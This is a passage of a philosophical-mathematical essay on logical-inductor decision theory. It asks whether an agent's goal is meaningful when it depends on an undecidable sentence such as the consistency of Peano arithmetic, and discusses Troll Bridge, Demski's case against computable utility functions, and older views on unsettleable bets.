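Whether the goal guides the agent depends on the limit a of φ's price and the value r of resting. The original goal and the reversed one lead to different behaviour only when r lies between a and 1 − a. For example, if a is 0.55, building is worth 0.55 under the original goal and 0.45 under the reversed one, so the agent builds under both if r is less than 0.45. If a is exactly one half, r cannot lie between a and 1 − a, and the agent treats the two goals alike except in how it breaks a tie.

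Changing the truth of φ while every proof stays the same doesn't change the agent's actions, because the list of theorems determines the inductor's prices and the prices determine the actions. This test is awkward to set up when φ says that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, some proof would end in 0=1 and the deductive process would eventually list it. We can make φ false without changing the proofs only by reading it as a claim about a non-standard model.

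A better case is a goal that depends on whether a program that prints 0s and 1s forever prints infinitely many 1s. No finite stretch of output confirms or refutes this. If we learned that PA neither proves nor refutes it, we still wouldn't know whether it was true, and the agent would behave the same way in either case. If we learned the same about the sentence stating that PA is consistent, we would know it was true, since an inconsistent theory refutes every sentence. The agent can't reason this way from its list of theorems, because PA can't prove that it fails to refute that sentence.

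The agent will pay for information about φ. Suppose someone offers to tell it whether φ is true before it chooses today. With a price of 0.7, the agent expects 0.7 from building without the answer. With the answer, it would build if φ is true and rest if φ is false, and so expects

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

It should give up at most 0.12 to learn the answer. An agent whose price is 0.3 expects 0.4 from resting without the answer and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it learns the answer first, so it should give up at most 0.18.

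But neither agent should pay much for more theorems of PA. The price of φ converges, so for large n the price on day 2^n is close to the price on day n. The inductor learns this pattern and assigns a probability near 1 to its later price being close to today's. If today's price is 0.7 and the agent would build, it expects that building will still be the better choice at the later price. An answer is worth paying for only if it comes from someone who knows more than PA can prove, such as a mathematician who accepts ZFC, and the agent has some reason to trust that person.

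Adding φ as an axiom also changes what the agent does, because the price of φ then tends to 1 and an agent that had been resting at a price of 0.3 starts to build. But if "not φ" is added instead, the price of φ tends to 0 and the agent rests forever, even though the added axiom is false. PA with "not φ" added is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, so no contradiction ever arises to reveal the error. Any connection between the agent's behaviour and the truth of φ must therefore come from the designer's reasons for choosing one axiom over the other.

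### Wishing that φ were true

In all four tests, the payoff depends on the action and φ together, which makes building a kind of bet. A designer could instead set the utility to 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, whatever the agent does. The agent can't affect this utility, because no action changes whether PA is consistent. If the market also treats φ as independent of the agent's action, building and resting are both worth 0.7. Adding this utility to another goal, such as earning money, then raises the value of every action by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

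LIDT compares conditional expectations, so the goal can favour an action only if the price of φ given that action differs from its price given the alternative. If the agent explores at a fixed rate and soon has a record of what it did, a trader can remove any lasting difference.

Suppose φ costs 70 cents, but 80 cents conditional on the agent resting. A trader sells the conditional contract for 80 cents. If the agent builds, the contract lapses. If the agent rests, the trader owes one ordinary share of φ once the action is recorded, buys it for about 70 cents and keeps 10 cents. The price of φ converges, so in the long run it can't move far between the two trades, and exploration ensures that the agent keeps resting on some of these days. A permanent gap would therefore bring unlimited profit, even if φ is never settled. Because a logical inductor rules out such profit, the values of building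 and resting approach each other, and the agent's choice depends on small remaining price differences or the tie-breaking rule.

Without exploration, the prices of φ conditional on different actions can stay different. A wealthy trader can make resting falsely look like evidence that PA is inconsistent, and if the agent then never rests, the trader never loses money. A proof can also connect the action to φ, as in Troll Bridge, where an agent that uses the chicken rule acts as if it controlled the consistency of PA.

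In Troll Bridge, the conditional price may be an accurate forecast and still be a bad reason for refusing to cross. The consistency of PA doesn't depend on any agent's program, so an agent gains nothing by avoiding bad news about PA. An evidential decision theorist might object that treating a choice as evidence helps the agent in Newcomb's problem, but there the prediction depends on the agent's program.

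### Preferences without a computable utility function

Some sentences about endless futures do depend on what the agent does, such as "the agent presses the button on some day". *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses this example. The agent gets 10 if it presses the button on any day and −10 if it never does. A complete history can be written as an endless string, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0s elsewhere. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds the 1, but if every digit is 0, it never reaches a point where it can output −10. So no program can compute this utility from the history.

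Demski's target is the view that a rational agent's utility must be a computable function of complete descriptions of the world. That view would forbid the button preference, although it is easy to state and seems reasonable. Demski's answer is that an agent never has to evaluate a complete world. In a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed, the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, and the value of an event must be the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities:

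V(E) = [P(E and A) × V(E and A) + P(E and not A) × V(E and not A)] / P(E).

If E is "the agent builds", A is φ, and φ is independent of the action, the value of building is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The agent doesn't need to be able to determine which complete worlds make φ true.

It also has to revise its values sensibly as time passes. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button, 1/4 that it presses it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After k days without a press, the probability that it ever presses is 1/(1 + 2^k). Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Each of these numbers takes a moment to compute, although no program computes the utility itself. (An agent with these beliefs would press the button at once.)

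Demski prefers a version based on logical induction. It replaces the utility function with a logically uncertain variable and requires only that traders can't exploit the agent's expectations. By this standard, the build-or-rest goal is legitimate because the agent has coherent preferences between building and resting, which is all that decision theory requires.

Demski accepts that such an agent can go badly wrong. If waiting brings some benefit, the agent might put off pressing forever while believing each day that it will press later. Suppose the prize starts at 10 and doubles every day, and the agent always thinks it has a 90 percent chance of pressing later if it waits today. On the first day, waiting is worth at least

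0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17,

compared with 10 for pressing now, and the advantage grows every day. The agent never presses and gets −10. Its belief is coherent in the same way that non-standard numbers are consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. Demski says we might strongly object to a system that behaved like this, and leaves open what feedback could prevent it.

When the prize is bounded, the theorem that limiting credences stay above 0 for sentences PA cannot refute gives some protection against waiting forever. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 11 − 1/n. If the agent never pressed, "the agent never presses" would be true, so PA could not refute it and its limiting credence would be positive. Suppose that credence is 0.01. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 10 = 10.79 in the limit, while pressing is worth at least 10.8 from day 5 onwards. An agent that values pressing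 correctly must therefore press eventually, guided by its credence in a sentence that no proof settles.

A reviewer of Demski's post doubts that we need such preferences. With the prize just described, no policy is best, because pressing a day later is always slightly better and never pressing is the worst result. The reviewer also points out that the expectations may be as hard to compute as the utility. Suppose someone chooses a program at random at the start, and the button is pressed on day n if that program halts after n steps. We can compute the chance of a press on any given day, but no program can compute the chance that the button is ever pressed, which is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts.

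A logical inductor would still have an expectation for that constant, but it would converge to a value that is too high, because the limiting credence is 1 for programs that halt and positive for some that never halt. Demski replied to the reviewer that optimality has to be subjective in such problems, since there is no foolproof way to tell that an agent will procrastinate forever. He wants the theory to allow the widest range of coherent preferences, so that it doesn't rule out some that people really have. This is a good reason not to demand a computable utility function, but it doesn't connect the agent's credence to the truth.

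### Bets that nobody can settle

The usual argument for coherence relies on bets, but nobody can settle a bet on φ. Marschak (1974), in *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities*, raised the same difficulty about scientific theories, most of which he called "urns sealed forever". People can bet on the next ball drawn from a sealed urn, because they will see it, but they can't bet on what the urn contains unless somebody opens it.

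He put the question to a group of statisticians and decision theorists. Most who replied agreed that the probability of a theory is a figure of speech. It is useful as a step in a calculation, because after many observations it helps us assign probabilities to events we will observe. A few saw no problem, because they would call any number a person names a probability, even if none of the person's choices reveal it.

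Bruno de Finetti had taken a similar position in *Probabilism* (1931), where he called it meaningless to say that a law of nature is true. He thought science lost nothing by this, because a law keeps its practical value through the events it leads us to expect.

This defence doesn't work for the price of φ. The events we would expect from φ are failed searches for a contradiction in PA. But a logical inductor comes to expect each such search to fail whether its price for φ tends to 0.99 or to 0.01, and it doesn't use that price to make the forecast. Assuming φ can help with other forecasts, because some theorems that have only very long proofs in PA have short proofs once φ is an axiom. A trader that assumes φ could make money on these theorems by pricing them early, but nothing in the criterion makes the price of φ rise as a result.

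Marschak also insisted that a probability must be observable in what people do. By that standard, our agent has a credence in φ, because it switches from building to resting at 0.7 as the designer gradually raises the payoff for resting. But nothing the agent receives will ever depend on whether it was right to build, whereas a person choosing between two bets has a reason to choose carefully because one of them will pay. Whether the agent's goal has content therefore depends partly on whether a preference is enough or the agent must also be able to gain or lose by it.

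Philosophers who defended probabilities for mathematical sentences mostly considered sentences that someone might later prove. Ian Hacking (1967) proposed judging people's probabilities only against what they know, so that a bookmaker could not show them to be irrational by using a theorem they had never seen. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as close to his in spirit, though they find his methods unsatisfactory. Hacking's standard becomes stricter as a person learns more mathematics, but an agent that learns only the theorems of PA never learns enough for the standard to rule out either answer about φ.

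Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, gave probabilities to sentences of the form "A logically implies B" to explain how a new theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. On Garber's view, it was the discovery of this logical connection that raised confidence in the theory. The sentence φ is closely related, because it denies that the axioms of PA imply 0=1. But scientists discover that one thing implies another by deriving the second from the first, and no derivation from the axioms of PA can establish φ.

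Haim Gaifman (2004) applied the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences and to the deductions that a reasoner has the resources to make. A probability then reflects a shortage of time or computing power. This suits a remote digit of π, which enough computing would settle, but not φ, because an agent that had seen every theorem of PA would still be uncertain about it.

In 1964, Gaifman proposed a stronger requirement, that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances hold. The consistency of PA is the universal claim that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. A logical inductor violates the requirement because its price for φ converges to a value below 1. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem in general. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a theorem of Will Sawin and Demski that no program can even approximate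 beliefs that meet Gaifman's requirement, are coherent in a weak sense and never become certain of what the axioms leave open. A designer can make the price of φ approach 1 by adding φ as an axiom, but other true universal claims will still have limiting credences below 1.

### Claims about the world that nobody can check

People often pursue goals without ever finding out whether they succeeded. For example, a traveller who will never return to a desert might leave a can of water there for whoever comes next. Leaving the can is worth 1 if someone drinks from it and 0 if nobody does, while carrying it home is worth 0.4. The traveller thinks there is a 70 percent chance that someone will drink from it, and so leaves it.

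The traveller gets the same results as our agent in all the tests. If the can were useful only when nobody came, the traveller would take it home. The traveller would give up as much as 0.12 to learn whether somebody will come, and would respond to being told. But given the same evidence, the traveller acts the same way whether or not anyone is coming. Nobody would conclude from this that the traveller's goal has no content. So we can't decisively conclude that our agent's goal has no content just because its behaviour doesn't vary with the truth of φ when the proofs stay the same, or because its bet will never pay out.

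The comparison breaks down over where the 70 percent comes from. The traveller can count footprints, or ask how many earlier cans were found empty. Marschak notes that people who regard a series of trials as interchangeable will, after enough trials, agree closely on the probability of the next result. This holds even if they started far apart, as long as they agree on which events have a probability above zero. If a companion thought the chance of a passer-by was 30 percent, records of enough earlier cans would bring their two estimates close together.

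Two inductors whose prices for φ tend to 0.7 and 0.3 never converge on a common price, even though both receive every theorem of PA. Those theorems include related cases, since PA proves that many weaker theories are consistent. A trader could extrapolate from these to the consistency of PA itself, but it would never earn anything by being right, and the criterion doesn't require the market's prices to reflect that extrapolation.

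Empirical claims with no similar cases are a closer comparison to φ than the traveller example. Suppose two people disagree about what lies so far away that its light can never reach us, and nothing nearby bears on the question. They may disagree forever, because their opinions depend on what each assumed at the start. This shows only that people can be in the same position as the agent, not that the agent's credence is well founded.

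The two cases still differ in who could know the answer. An observer in the distant region could look, but no observer anywhere could finish checking all the proofs of PA, though a single contradiction would refute φ. Mathematicians instead believe that PA is consistent because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers. An inductor that receives only the theorems of PA can't use this reason, but its designer can, so a designer who wants the agent to build only if PA is consistent can add φ to the axioms. If the designer has no opinion about a sentence either, the agent can still act on the market's settled price, but the designer has no reason to prefer that agent to one whose inductor settled on the opposite side.
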